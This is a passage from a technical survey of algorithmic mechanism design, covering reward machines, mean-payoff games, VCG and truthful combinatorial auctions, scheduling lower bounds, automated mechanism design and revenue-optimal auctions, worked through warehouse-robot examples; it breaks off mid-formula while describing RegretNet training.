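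As with a single agent, some behaviour requires a reward with memory, meaning one that depends on what happened earlier. For example, if a robot gets a fixed reward for visiting each of two docks, alternating between them never earns more than always visiting the dock with the higher reward. The robot will prefer to alternate if it is rewarded only when it visits a different dock from last time.

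*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) uses reward machines to set such payments for several agents. The designer receives its own mean payoff minus what it pays out, and the budget limits the payment at each step. The designer wants to raise its payoff in either the best or the worst equilibrium by more than a given amount. The optimum may need infinite memory, so the method finds a finite machine that comes as close to the optimum as the designer specifies.

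A computer that gets instant answers to NP questions can solve both versions in polynomial time, and each version is NP-hard or coNP-hard. This upper bound is within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the extra flexibility does not make the problem harder than the "every" version with fixed subsidies and GR(1) goals. The comparison is inexact because the designers have different goals and budgets.

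*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that history-dependent incentives are also more powerful than fixed ones when agents' utilities are formulas in a quantitative temporal logic rather than mean payoffs. Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), extends this work to designers who observe only part of what the agents do, and to agents that influence one another by transferring limited resources. Its second half drops the assumption of perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational choice is often intractable.

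### Faster algorithms for mean-payoff games

Computing a punishment value means solving a two-agent zero-sum mean-payoff game. The agents take turns moving a token around a graph, and one tries to maximise the average payoff while the other tries to minimise it. Deciding whether the value exceeds a threshold is in both NP and coNP, but for decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm. Parity games, which verification software uses to check temporal properties, are closely related. Each position in a parity game has a number, and one agent wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even.

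In October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* included quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance moves, and for games that combine mean payoffs with parity conditions. Lu and colleagues give the running time for games with chance moves as

2^(O((log L)²)),

where L is the length of the input. The algorithm of Soleymani and Farina from the same month also covers mean-payoff games and parity games with chance moves. It does so by a more general route, since OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the value of one position never lowers the value of another. Ordinary parity games had had quasi-polynomial algorithms since 2017.

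A month later, Lu and colleagues went further and solved deterministic mean-payoff games, which have no chance moves, in polynomial time. This follows from their algorithm for games with a fixed number of chance positions, since that number can be zero. Parity games reduce to deterministic mean-payoff games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time.

None of these results improves the complexity classes for equilibrium design. A designer can now compute the punishment values in polynomial time instead of guessing the punishments, which makes it easier to check whether a given path is an equilibrium. But the hardness comes from other parts of the problem, which remain hard even when these values are known, such as checking an LTL formula, finding a path that satisfies all the agents at once, or ruling out every bad equilibrium.

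### Changing the objectives of delegates

When several principals each have a delegate, such as a robot or negotiating software, they may be unable to predict which equilibrium the delegates will reach. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2021 that the principals can sometimes still agree on new instructions that leave each of them at least as well off as under the original ones, whatever the delegates would have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this a safe Pareto improvement.

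In a warehouse version of their example, two firms' robots meet at a crossing. Each can push or yield, at full speed or slowly. The payoffs to the firms are:

| | Fast push | Fast yield | Slow push | Slow yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast push** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| **Fast yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| **Slow push** | −2, 3 | −2, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Slow yield** | −2, 3 | −2, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

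Yielding at full speed is better than either slow action whatever the other robot does, so by default the robots use only the fast actions and may crash, for a loss of 5 each. The firms instead agree to have both robots use only the slow actions but value the outcomes as if they were moving fast. Each robot then treats a slow collision as a loss of 5, although its firm loses only 1.

The robots now face a game with the same payoffs as the fast game. If they play identical games the same way, they push and yield as they would have in the fast game. They bump where they would have crashed, and every other outcome gives the firms the same payoff as before. The firms do not need to know how likely a crash was.

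In the mixed equilibrium of the fast game, each robot pushes with probability 1/6, and each firm gets 0.83 on average. The new instructions raise this average to 0.94, but only because they give the robots a false cost for a slow collision. With the true cost, the robots would push half the time in the mixed equilibrium, and each firm would get only 0.5. Both firms must also keep to the agreement, because a firm that secretly sent a fast robot against a slow one would get 3.

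To find such an improvement, the principals match each action that the delegates might use by default with a replacement. For every combination of default actions, the replacements must give each principal at least as high a payoff. The principals then give the delegates new objectives that assign the old payoffs to the replacements. Checking a proposed match is easy, but finding one resembles finding a copy of one network inside another. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete under their assumptions about how delegates play.

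The search is manageable when the delegates have few plausible actions. If each of two delegates has twenty actions but would use only three by default, there are about 47 million ways to assign distinct replacements, which a computer can check one by one. If each would use ten by default, there are about 4 × 10²³ ways, too many to check like this.

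## Getting truthful reports when the best outcome is hard to compute

The promises and subsidies in the previous section required the operator to know what every outcome was worth to every agent. If only the leasing firms know this, the operator has to rely on their reports.

Suppose the operator has two loading docks, A and B, to hand out for the night. Red values dock A at 10, Blue values dock B at 8, and Green values the two docks together at 19 but has no use for just one. Welfare is highest if Green gets both. The firms would exaggerate their values if the docks were free and understate them if the winners paid their own bids.

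The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, removes both temptations. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss it imposes on the others. This loss is the highest total value the others could have had without the agent, minus the total value they get from the chosen outcome. Green pays 18 − 0 = 18, and Red and Blue pay nothing.

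The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. An agent's utility, which is its true value minus its payment, equals

its true value for the outcome + the others' reported value for the outcome − the others' best total without it.

The agent cannot influence the last term. If it reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so lying cannot increase that sum. The argument holds even if the other agents lie.

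### The payments need the exact optimum

A combinatorial auction lets bidders name prices for bundles of items, as the firms do for the docks. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* that finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if every bidder is single-minded, meaning it wants one particular bundle and nothing less. The problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends reduces to this one. Create one item for each pair of people who are not friends, and let each person bid 1 for the bundle of all items that involve them. Two bundles overlap exactly when the two people are not friends, so the largest set of compatible bids is the largest group of mutual friends.

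A designer might therefore choose the winners with a fast greedy rule and keep the VCG payments. Lehmann and colleagues use the same numbers as in the dock example to show that this rewards lying. Their greedy rule ranks the bids by price per item and accepts each one that does not conflict with an earlier winner. Red offers 10 per dock, Green 9.5 and Blue 8, so Red and Blue win, for a welfare of 18 instead of the optimal 19. Without Red, the rule would have accepted Green's bid of 19. With Red, the other bidders get only Blue's 8, so Red pays 19 − 8 = 11 for a dock that it values at 10. If Red had bid 9, Green would have won and Red would have paid nothing, so lying raises Red's utility from −1 to 0.

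### Prices for single-minded bidders

Changing the payments fixes this. Under the greedy rule, a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more or asks for fewer items. A rule with this property is called monotone, and it gives each bidder a critical value, the lowest amount it could bid and win. Lehmann and colleagues charge winners their critical value and losers nothing. Red pays 9.5, because Green's bid would outrank Red's if Red bid any less. Blue pays nothing, because it would win however little it bid.

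Red's bid now determines whether it wins but not how much it pays. A truthful bid wins if Red values the dock at more than the 9.5 it would pay and loses if Red values it at less, which is the outcome Red prefers in each case. Asking for extra items cannot lower the price.

Ranking bids by price per item can waste a lot of welfare, since a bid of 1.01 for one item would beat a bid of 100 for all 100 items. Ranking by total price can too, since a bid of 1.01 for all 100 items would beat 100 separate bids of 1. Lehmann and colleagues rank bids by price divided by the square root of the number of items in the bid. With m items for sale, this guarantees at least 1/√m of the best possible welfare.

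To see why, suppose a winning bid offers a price of a for w items. At most w bids in the best allocation overlap with it and rank no higher, since each contains a different one of the w items. Such a bid for s items has a price of at most a√(s/w). The sizes of these bundles add up to at most m, so the square roots of their sizes add up to at most √(wm), and the prices of the bids add up to at most a√m.

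For 100 items, the guarantee is only a tenth of the optimum. But no polynomial-time algorithm, truthful or not, can guarantee noticeably more unless NP = ZPP, which would mean that randomised algorithms that never make mistakes could solve every problem in NP in expected polynomial time. So for single-minded bidders, requiring truthfulness makes the best guarantee achievable in polynomial time essentially no worse.

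The remedy fails when a bidder is interested in two different bundles. Suppose Red bids 10 for dock A, and Green is interested in either dock B alone or both docks. In a truthful mechanism, the prices Green faces cannot depend on its own report, or it would report whatever made its bundle cheapest. So Green must pay a fixed extra amount d to get both docks instead of just B. If Green values B at 9 and both docks at 21, ranking bids by price per item gives it both, and truthfulness requires d to be at most 12. If Green values B at 1 and both docks at 19, the same ranking gives it only B, and truthfulness requires d to be at least 18. No d meets both conditions, so no payments can make this rule truthful.

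### The cost of truthfulness when time is limited

In *On the hardness of being truthful*, Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008) found the first large gap between what truthful and ordinary algorithms can achieve in polynomial time. In their problem, the designer chooses k of m public projects, such as charging stations, that all agents will share. Each agent's valuation is submodular, meaning that a project adds less value the more projects are already chosen.

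The blog post *Incentives, computation, and privacy* (2008) explains the result. A greedy algorithm that keeps adding whichever project adds the most value achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best welfare, but agents can gain by lying. VCG is truthful and achieves the best welfare, but it has to solve an NP-hard problem. A mechanism that is both truthful and fast cannot guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best welfare.

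The proof first shows that every truthful mechanism for this problem is a version of VCG that considers only a fixed list of outcomes. A short list misses too many good outcomes. A list long enough to beat 1/√m must include every way of choosing from some fairly large group of projects, so the mechanism would have to solve a smaller NP-hard problem exactly. This bound on running time must be conditional, because VCG could run in polynomial time if P = NP. Papadimitriou and colleagues also prove a version that limits communication instead of time.

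The gap narrows if the designer tolerates small gains from lying. A differentially private algorithm adds enough randomness that one agent's report hardly changes the probability of any outcome, so no agent can gain much by misreporting. If each agent's value is at most 1 and the designer allows a gain of at most γ from lying, such an algorithm loses welfare on the order of k · log m · log(1/γ)/γ. This loss does not grow with the number of agents, so it matters little in a large fleet where the best projects benefit most robots.

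In auctions, truthful mechanisms need not resemble VCG, and nobody has a full list of them. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski, 2010) avoids the need for one by studying the menu of bundles and prices that one bidder faces once the others have reported. A truthful mechanism must give the bidder its favourite entry. Dobzinski proves that a mechanism with a good welfare guarantee must sometimes produce a menu with exponentially many bundles at almost the same price. If the bidder has a tiny bonus value for one of these bundles, finding it takes exponentially many queries when each query reveals the value of only one bundle. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no efficient truthful mechanism using such queries can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best welfare for submodular bidders, where m is the number of items.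 Efficient algorithms that need not be truthful guarantee 1 − 1/e.

Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove a similar limit when bidders submit short, complete descriptions of their valuations instead of answering such simple questions. They use the solutions of a logical formula to mark the bonus bundles, so finding the bidder's favourite bundle means solving the formula. Deterministic truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total value in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms with one-sided error could solve every problem in NP.

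Randomised mechanisms can be truthful in expectation, meaning honesty maximises an agent's average utility over the mechanism's random choices. Dobzinski and Vondrák show that even these mechanisms cannot guarantee a constant fraction unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NP. Ruling out either possibility would prove P ≠ NP, so both remain open.

For arbitrary valuations, randomisation can make a mechanism truthful without weakening its welfare guarantee. Lavi and Swamy start from a relaxed problem in which bidders can receive fractions of bundles. A linear program solves this problem exactly, so VCG is truthful for it. They then divide all the fractions by a constant α and run a lottery over real allocations that gives each bidder its bundles with these probabilities. They also divide every payment by α, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The resulting mechanism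 is truthful in expectation and guarantees about 1/√m of the best welfare, the same as the best efficient algorithms.

### Limits on communication

Even with unlimited computing power, bidders may have too many values to report, because the number of bundles doubles with every extra item. Communication bounds count only the bits that the bidders and the auctioneer exchange, so they hold whether or not P equals NP.

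The table shows how close an auction can get to the best welfare with polynomial communication. The results come from the summaries of the field in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) and *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). Each class of valuations includes the classes above it, and factors that contain m ignore constants.

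| Valuations | Best factor without truthfulness | Best known deterministic truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes: a price rise for one item never makes a bidder drop another | 1 | 1 (VCG) |
| Submodular | Between 1.23 and 1.58 | √(m/log m) |
| XOS: a bundle's value is its highest total on any of several price lists | 1.58 | √(m/log m) |
| Subadditive: two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their values | 2 | √(m/log m) |
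| Arbitrary | √m | m/log m |

For 1,000 items, √(m/log m) is about 10. Nobody knows whether the gaps in the middle rows are real, because the proven separations are far smaller. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) proved the first separation in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. With two XOS bidders, an ordinary protocol guarantees 3/4 of the best welfare, but no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 74.6%. Their proof uses an earlier theorem of Dobzinski's, which converts any such mechanism into a protocol where both bidders send a single message at the same time. They show that such protocols cannot guarantee 3/4.

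The bound does not show a gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary protocols for three XOS bidders, because even ordinary protocols then guarantee only about 70%. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) found such a gap for three bidders with a mix of subadditive and single-minded valuations. Truthful mechanisms cannot achieve a factor below 2.73, while ordinary protocols achieve 2. Qiu and colleagues showed that this gap does not extend to large numbers of bidders, because the best factor without truthfulness then rises to 3.

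Randomised truthful mechanisms get much closer to the best outcome than the deterministic ones in the table. For XOS bidders and m items, one of them gets within a factor of about (log log m)², which is around 11 for 1,000 items and grows extremely slowly. Bidders in these mechanisms have to say which bundle they would buy at given prices. Assadi and colleagues point out that working this out can be NP-hard, even for submodular valuations.

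These interactive auctions are usually called truthful if honesty is each bidder's best strategy as long as the other bidders act consistently with some valuation. Qiu studies the stricter requirement that honesty be best however the others behave. Suppose Alice can open with message X or Y, and Bob helps her after X and hurts her after Y, although no valuation would lead him to do so. If Alice's valuation calls for Y, she gains by sending X instead. To prevent this, a mechanism must limit how much later messages can depend on earlier ones.

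For gross substitutes, VCG finds the exact optimum with polynomial communication, but Qiu proves that deterministic mechanisms that meet the stricter requirement cannot achieve an approximation factor better than about (m/log m)^(1/7). The difference between the two requirements matters for learned software agents, whose behavior may not match the strategy for any valuation. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes that learning AI systems began participating in mechanisms and designing them in 2023.

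### A limit from incentives alone

With unlimited time and communication, VCG achieves the best possible welfare, but it works only for objectives that are sums. If the operator wants the last task to finish as early as possible, requiring truthful reports can delay that finish, however much computing power is available.

In Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem, the goal is to finish a set of tasks as early as possible using n robots. Each robot privately knows how long it would take for each task, and payments compensate the robots for their time. VCG minimises total working time, so it gives each task to the robot that is fastest at it. If there are fifty robots and fifty tasks, and each task takes robot 1 an hour and any other robot 1.01 hours, VCG gives all the tasks to robot 1, which needs 50 hours. Giving each robot one task would take only 1.01 hours. VCG never takes more than n times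 the shortest possible finishing time, and in 1999 Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better factor.

Requiring truthfulness can rule out the fastest schedule, as a small example shows. Two robots share four tasks that take either of them an hour each, and the mechanism gives them two each. Now robot 1's times for its own two tasks fall to almost zero, and its times for the other two rise to 1.01 hours. Robot 1's payment can depend only on which tasks it gets and on robot 2's report. Given those payments, robot 1 already found its two tasks at least as good as any other set, and the change in times makes them strictly better, so a truthful mechanism must leave it with exactly those two. Robot 2 is still busy for two hours, although moving one of its tasks to robot 1 would finish everything in about one.

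For two decades, the proven lower bound on the factor rose only from 2 to 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) then raised it to 1 + √(n − 1) for n robots, and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) raised it to n. The 2023 proof uses cases in which a hub robot shares one task with each of the other n − 1 robots. For any truthful mechanism, there is such a case in which the hub gets all the shared tasks, which take it about n − 1 hours in total, although each of the other robots could do its task in one hour. The hub also has an hour-long task of its own, so it finishes after about n hours instead of one. The bound holds even for mechanisms with unlimited running time. Without the truthfulness requirement, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of 2.

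Two papers from November 2026 settled how much randomisation can help. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proved by different methods that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2. For fifty robots, randomisation therefore lowers the limit from 50 to 25.5. Anastasiadis and colleagues, who used generative AI to help develop their proof, also give a randomised mechanism with a factor of n/2 plus lower-order terms.

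Wang and colleagues explain where the half comes from. If there is only one shared task, nothing in the input distinguishes the hub from the task's other robot, so on average the hub gets half of the task. When many more tasks are added, the mechanism should move the hub's share to the other robots, but truthfulness limits how much the allocation of one task can change when others are added. The hub can therefore end up with about half of the n − 1 shared tasks as well as its own task, which takes (n − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

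### When the designer knows the distribution

All these guarantees require honesty to be best for every possible set of reports. A designer who has dealt with the same firms for years may know how their values are distributed and may accept Bayesian truthfulness, which requires only that honesty is best on average if the other agents are honest and their values follow the known distribution. A general reduction can turn any approximation algorithm for welfare into a mechanism that is truthful in this weaker sense and has almost the same expected welfare.

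Jason Hartline and Brendan Lucier showed this in 2010 for agents whose private information is a single number. Suppose a firm's value for a dock is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the algorithm gives it the dock with probability 20%, 80% or 50% respectively. A firm with value 3 may prefer to report 2. Their mechanism fixes this by replacing any report of 2 or 3 with a random choice between the two, so a firm with either value wins with probability 65%. A higher report now never lowers the chance of winning, so suitable payments make truthful reporting the firm's best choice. The algorithm still receives 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so nothing changes for the other agents. The firm's expected value from the dock rises from 1.1 to 1.15.

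If an agent has separate values for many outcomes, its types have no natural order from low to high. Hartline and co-authors handled this case by matching. For each agent, the mechanism draws some imaginary rivals from the agent's distribution, along with one more stand-in report than there are rivals. A stand-in's value to the agent or a rival is what they would expect the outcome to be worth to them if the algorithm received that stand-in as the report. The mechanism matches the agent and its rivals to the stand-ins to maximise total value, charges VCG payments for the match, and runs the algorithm on the agent's stand-in. VCG is practical here because finding the best matching takes only polynomial time.

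Computing the expected values exactly can be #P-hard, and estimating them from samples introduces errors that leave agents a small incentive to lie. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) shows how to remove that incentive completely. In the simplest case, with one agent and several stand-ins, the mechanism picks a stand-in of expected value v with probability proportional to e^(λv), where a larger λ favours the best ones more strongly. This lottery exactly maximises the expected value plus a fixed bonus for randomness, so VCG-style payments still make honesty optimal.

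A computer can run the lottery without knowing v. Suppose two coins land heads with unknown probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. The computer picks a coin at random, flips it, and repeats until a coin lands heads. The coin that lands heads is the first one with probability exactly 2/3, so each coin is selected in proportion to its unknown probability. To get exponential weights, the computer replaces each flip with a number of flips drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and counts the result as heads only if every flip lands heads. For a coin that lands heads with probability v, this happens with probability e^(λ(v−1)). In the mechanism, runs of the algorithm on random reports replace the coin flips. This simple version can take time exponential in λ, but Dughmi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time version.

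The reduction requires that the designer can sample from each agent's distribution and that the agents' types are independent. With values between 0 and 1, the mechanism loses a small fixed amount of welfare, and the running time grows polynomially as the designer makes this amount smaller. The running time also grows with the number of possible types, and an agent with thirty separate values at ten levels each has 10³⁰ of them.

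The objective must also be welfare. For the different objective of minimizing a schedule's finishing time, Christodoulou and colleagues cite a Bayesian mechanism by Daskalakis and Weinberg that gets within a factor of 2 of the best truthful mechanism, but not of the best schedule.

Posted prices need less information. Agents take turns buying whatever they like at fixed prices, so they have nothing to gain by lying. For a single item and independent values, the designer only needs to know the median of the highest value among the agents. Setting the price at that median secures at least half of the expected highest value. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026) studies posted prices for many items, including when the designer has no samples from the distribution.

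## Letting a computer search for the mechanism

VCG is a general mechanism that does not use what the designer already knows about the agents. A designer who knows which types of agent may turn up, and how likely each is, can instead have a computer search for the best mechanism for that case. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed this approach, now called automated mechanism design. The input lists the possible outcomes, each agent's possible types with their probabilities, the value of each outcome to each type, and the designer's goal. The output is a rule that maps reports to outcomes. The approach also works where agents cannot make payments, which VCG requires.

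The computer only needs to search among truthful mechanisms. If agents would do best to lie to some mechanism, the designer can add software that takes their honest reports and submits each agent's best lie for them. The outcomes are the same, and no agent has a reason to lie to the software.

### One charger and three places to put it

Suppose the warehouse operator parks a mobile charger in the north hall, the south hall or the yard each night. Red's night is equally likely to be quiet or busy, and only Red knows which. There are no payments. The table is a warehouse version of an example from Conitzer and Sandholm.

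| | North | South | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red, quiet night** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Red, busy night** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An operator who knew Red's type would choose the yard on quiet nights and the north hall on busy ones, which gives an average welfare of 6. But if the operator had to rely on Red's reports to apply this rule, Red would report a busy night every time, since it prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0.

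Let q be the probabilities of the three places when Red reports a quiet night, and b the probabilities when it reports a busy one. The linear program is to maximise

½(q_N + 2q_S + 4q_Y) + ½(8b_N + 2b_S + 4b_Y),

where the probabilities are non-negative, each set of three sums to 1, and

- q_N + 2q_S ≥ b_N + 2b_S, so that Red is honest on quiet nights;
- 8b_N + 2b_S ≥ 8q_N + 2q_S, so that Red is honest on busy nights.

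Since the q's sum to 1, welfare on a quiet night is 4 − 3q_N − 2q_S, which is at most 4 − (q_N + 2q_S). By the first honesty condition, this is at most 4 − b_N − 2b_S. Welfare on a busy night is 4 + 4b_N − 2b_S. The two add up to at most 8 + 3b_N − 4b_S, which is at most 11, so no truthful rule averages more than 5.5.

One rule averages 5.5 by sending the charger north on busy nights and tossing a coin between the south hall and the yard on quiet ones. On a quiet night, Red expects 1 whether it lies or not. Without the coin, the best truthful rule sends the charger south on quiet nights and north on busy ones, and averages 5.

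### Why lotteries make the search easy

With two types and three outcomes there are only nine deterministic rules, so a computer can try them all, but with thirty types there are about 2 × 10¹⁴. The linear program for thirty types has 90 variables and 870 honesty conditions, which a standard solver can handle easily. For any fixed number of agents, the program's size is polynomial in the numbers of types and outcomes. If the designer requires a deterministic rule, every probability must be 0 or 1, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is then NP-complete, even with two agents and welfare as the goal.

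The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a network of people contains k people of whom no two are friends. Each agent's type is one of the n people. If both agents report the same person, the mechanism picks either a "high" outcome worth 2 to each agent or a "low" one worth 1 to each. If they report two people who are friends, it must give one agent 5n² and the other 1. The agent that gets 1 would gain by reporting the same person as the other agent if that person has the high outcome. So if two friends both have high outcomes, whichever agent gets 1 gains by lying. A truthful mechanism can therefore give high outcomes only to people who are not friends with one another, and maximising welfare means finding the largest such group.

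A coin toss removes the difficulty. If the mechanism favours each agent with probability 1/2, both expect more than 2 and neither is tempted, so everybody can have the high outcome whatever the network looks like.

Payments change the problem's complexity again. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a version whose complexity nobody has classified, in which the payments must sum to zero. The table covers a fixed number of agents and a designer who wants to maximise welfare.

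| Payments | Deterministic rules | Lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | NP-hard, even if only one agent reports | Polynomial time |
| Must sum to zero | Open | Polynomial time |
| Unrestricted, and an outsider may keep the surplus | Polynomial time (VCG) | Polynomial time |

Lotteries do not help with large numbers of agents, because the program needs a separate set of probabilities for every combination of reports. With three outcomes and two types per agent, that is 12 variables for two agents and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for fifty.

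### Selling more than one thing

A designer may also want revenue, for example from selling overnight dock slots. Roger Myerson solved the case of a single item in 1981. If a buyer's value has distribution function F and density f, its virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Under a standard regularity condition, the seller earns most by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided that value is not negative, and charging that bidder the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose Red's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Blue's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are then 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If Red bids 0.9 and Blue bids 1.3, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6, so Red wins despite bidding less and pays 0.8. This rule forces Blue, who usually values the item more, to bid higher. With a single buyer, the rule is a fixed price.

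Nothing so tidy works for two items, even with one additive buyer, whose value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2012), in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, give three small examples with independent values:

- If each item is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling them separately earns 2, but selling them only as a bundle at a price of 3 earns 2.25.
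- If each is worth 0 or 1, the bundle earns at most 0.75 and separate sales earn 1.
- If the first is worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3, the best mechanism offers both items for 4, or, for 2.5, the first item plus a half chance of the second. It earns 2.625, whereas no menu without lotteries earns more than 2.5.

The linear program from the charger example still applies, but the buyer now has a type for every combination of values. Fifty items with two possible values each give about 10¹⁵ types, although 150 numbers describe the whole problem. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find the optimal mechanism in expected polynomial time in general, unless ZPP contains P^#P. That would mean that a randomised algorithm that never errs could count the solutions of a logical formula in expected polynomial time. Researchers assume this is impossible but have not proved it, and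 a proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. The algorithms that refuted ETH can count solutions too, but they take far more than polynomial time.

The proof relaxes the linear program and treats its dual as a problem of routing flow between sets of items. In the instances it constructs, the optimal mechanism depends on how certain sets of integers rank by sum, and finding one set's rank means counting the sets with smaller sums. The result covers every auction format, including those that leave the hard computation to the bidders, because it shows that either finding the auction or running it must take too long.

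Banning lotteries does not make the search easy either. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, Matikas and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding the best deterministic mechanism is #P-hard, even when the designer knows that it consists of a price for each item and a price for the full set. If the number of items is fixed, finding the best deterministic mechanism takes polynomial time.

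### Turning the design problem into an ordinary one

When each buyer's possible types are few enough to list, the remaining obstacle is the number of buyers. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2012) removed this obstacle by describing a mechanism only through its reduced form, which gives the probability that each type of each buyer receives each item, averaged over the other buyers' types. With ten buyers, five types each and three items, the reduced form has 150 probabilities, whereas a full description covers nearly ten million combinations of reports. For additive buyers, revenue and the conditions for Bayesian truthfulness are linear in these probabilities and the expected payments.

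The hard part is telling which reduced forms a real mechanism can implement. Suppose two buyers want one dock, and each independently has a high or a low value with equal probability. The designer cannot promise a high-value buyer a 90% chance of winning, because the dock would then have to go to a high-value buyer 90% of the time, and one is present only 75% of the time.

The general test works the same way. It assigns each type of each buyer a weight for each item, then compares the reduced form's total weight with the maximum that any feasible allocation could achieve. A reduced form is feasible exactly when its total does not exceed this maximum for any choice of weights. Computing the maximum is an ordinary welfare problem, with the weights in place of the buyers' values. The ellipsoid method can therefore use an algorithm for welfare to find the best reduced form.

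The resulting mechanism picks one of several sets of weights at random, replaces each buyer's report with the corresponding virtual values, and runs the welfare algorithm on those. This is Myerson's rule, except that the computer finds the virtual values numerically and may randomise over them. Given a fast welfare algorithm that accepts negative values, the method gets within any chosen ε of the best revenue in time polynomial in 1/ε, the number of items and the total number of types.

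Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg's second paper, *Understanding Incentives* (2013), extended the reduction to other concave objectives, such as maximising the worst-off agent's expected value. The algorithm must then maximise the objective plus a virtual welfare term. Some such change is unavoidable, because earlier work had shown that no general reduction can leave the objective unchanged.

Virtual welfare can be much harder to maximise than welfare because it subtracts one type's value from another's, and the difference of two submodular functions can be almost any function. Cai and colleagues used this to show that even with one buyer whose valuation is submodular, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best revenue within any polynomial factor unless NP is contained in RP, which is an open question.

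### What simple prices guarantee

A seller can avoid most of this computation when selling to an additive buyer. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* that if the item values are independent, the better of selling the items separately and selling them all as one bundle earns a constant fraction of the best possible revenue.

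Suppose a buyer's value for each of 100 items is uniform between 0 and 1. If the items are sold separately, the best price for each is 1/2, which earns 25 in total on average. But the total value is almost always close to 50, so a bundle priced at 44.5 sells about 97% of the time and earns about 43 on average. Bundling fails when most of the value comes from rare, very large values for single items, but separate prices do well in those cases.

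The first proof guaranteed a sixth of the best revenue. The factor of 6 fell to 5.2 in 2015 and did not improve again until 2026, when several groups lowered it at about the same time. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, proved a factor of 2.5, so the better of the two simple schemes always earns at least 40% of the optimum. They also found a case in which it earns less than 46% of the optimum.

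*A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) shows that for regular distributions, selling only the bundle earns at least half as much as the best mechanism for one buyer. The proof uses an auction of the bundle between two buyers with the same distribution of values, where the winner pays the loser's bid. This auction earns at least as much as the best mechanism for one buyer, and the seller can run it without knowing the distribution. Each buyer faces the other's bid as a fixed price, and no fixed price earns more from one buyer than the best bundle price, so the auction earns at most twice as much as selling the bundle to one buyer at that price.

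With several additive buyers, choosing between separate sales and one bundle no longer guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. According to *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), the seller can restore the guarantee by replacing the bundle with a VCG auction that charges each buyer an entry fee. Correlation between a buyer's values for different items is a bigger problem, because Babaioff and colleagues note that neither separate sales nor bundling then guarantees any fixed fraction.

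### Training a network to run the auction

The theorems do not rule out mechanisms that do better than simple prices but come without a guarantee. In a line of work called differentiable economics, Paul Dütting and colleagues trained a neural network, RegretNet, that takes the bids as input and outputs the allocation and the payments. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) explain in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* that the network's architecture enforces some rules, such as never allocating an item twice. Truthfulness is encouraged only through a penalty during training.

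For each bidder, the penalty depends on the most it could gain by misreporting, averaged over sampled bids. This quantity is also called regret, though it differs from the regret of a learning agent. Training minimises

−revenue + Σ λᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2) Σ regretᵢ²,

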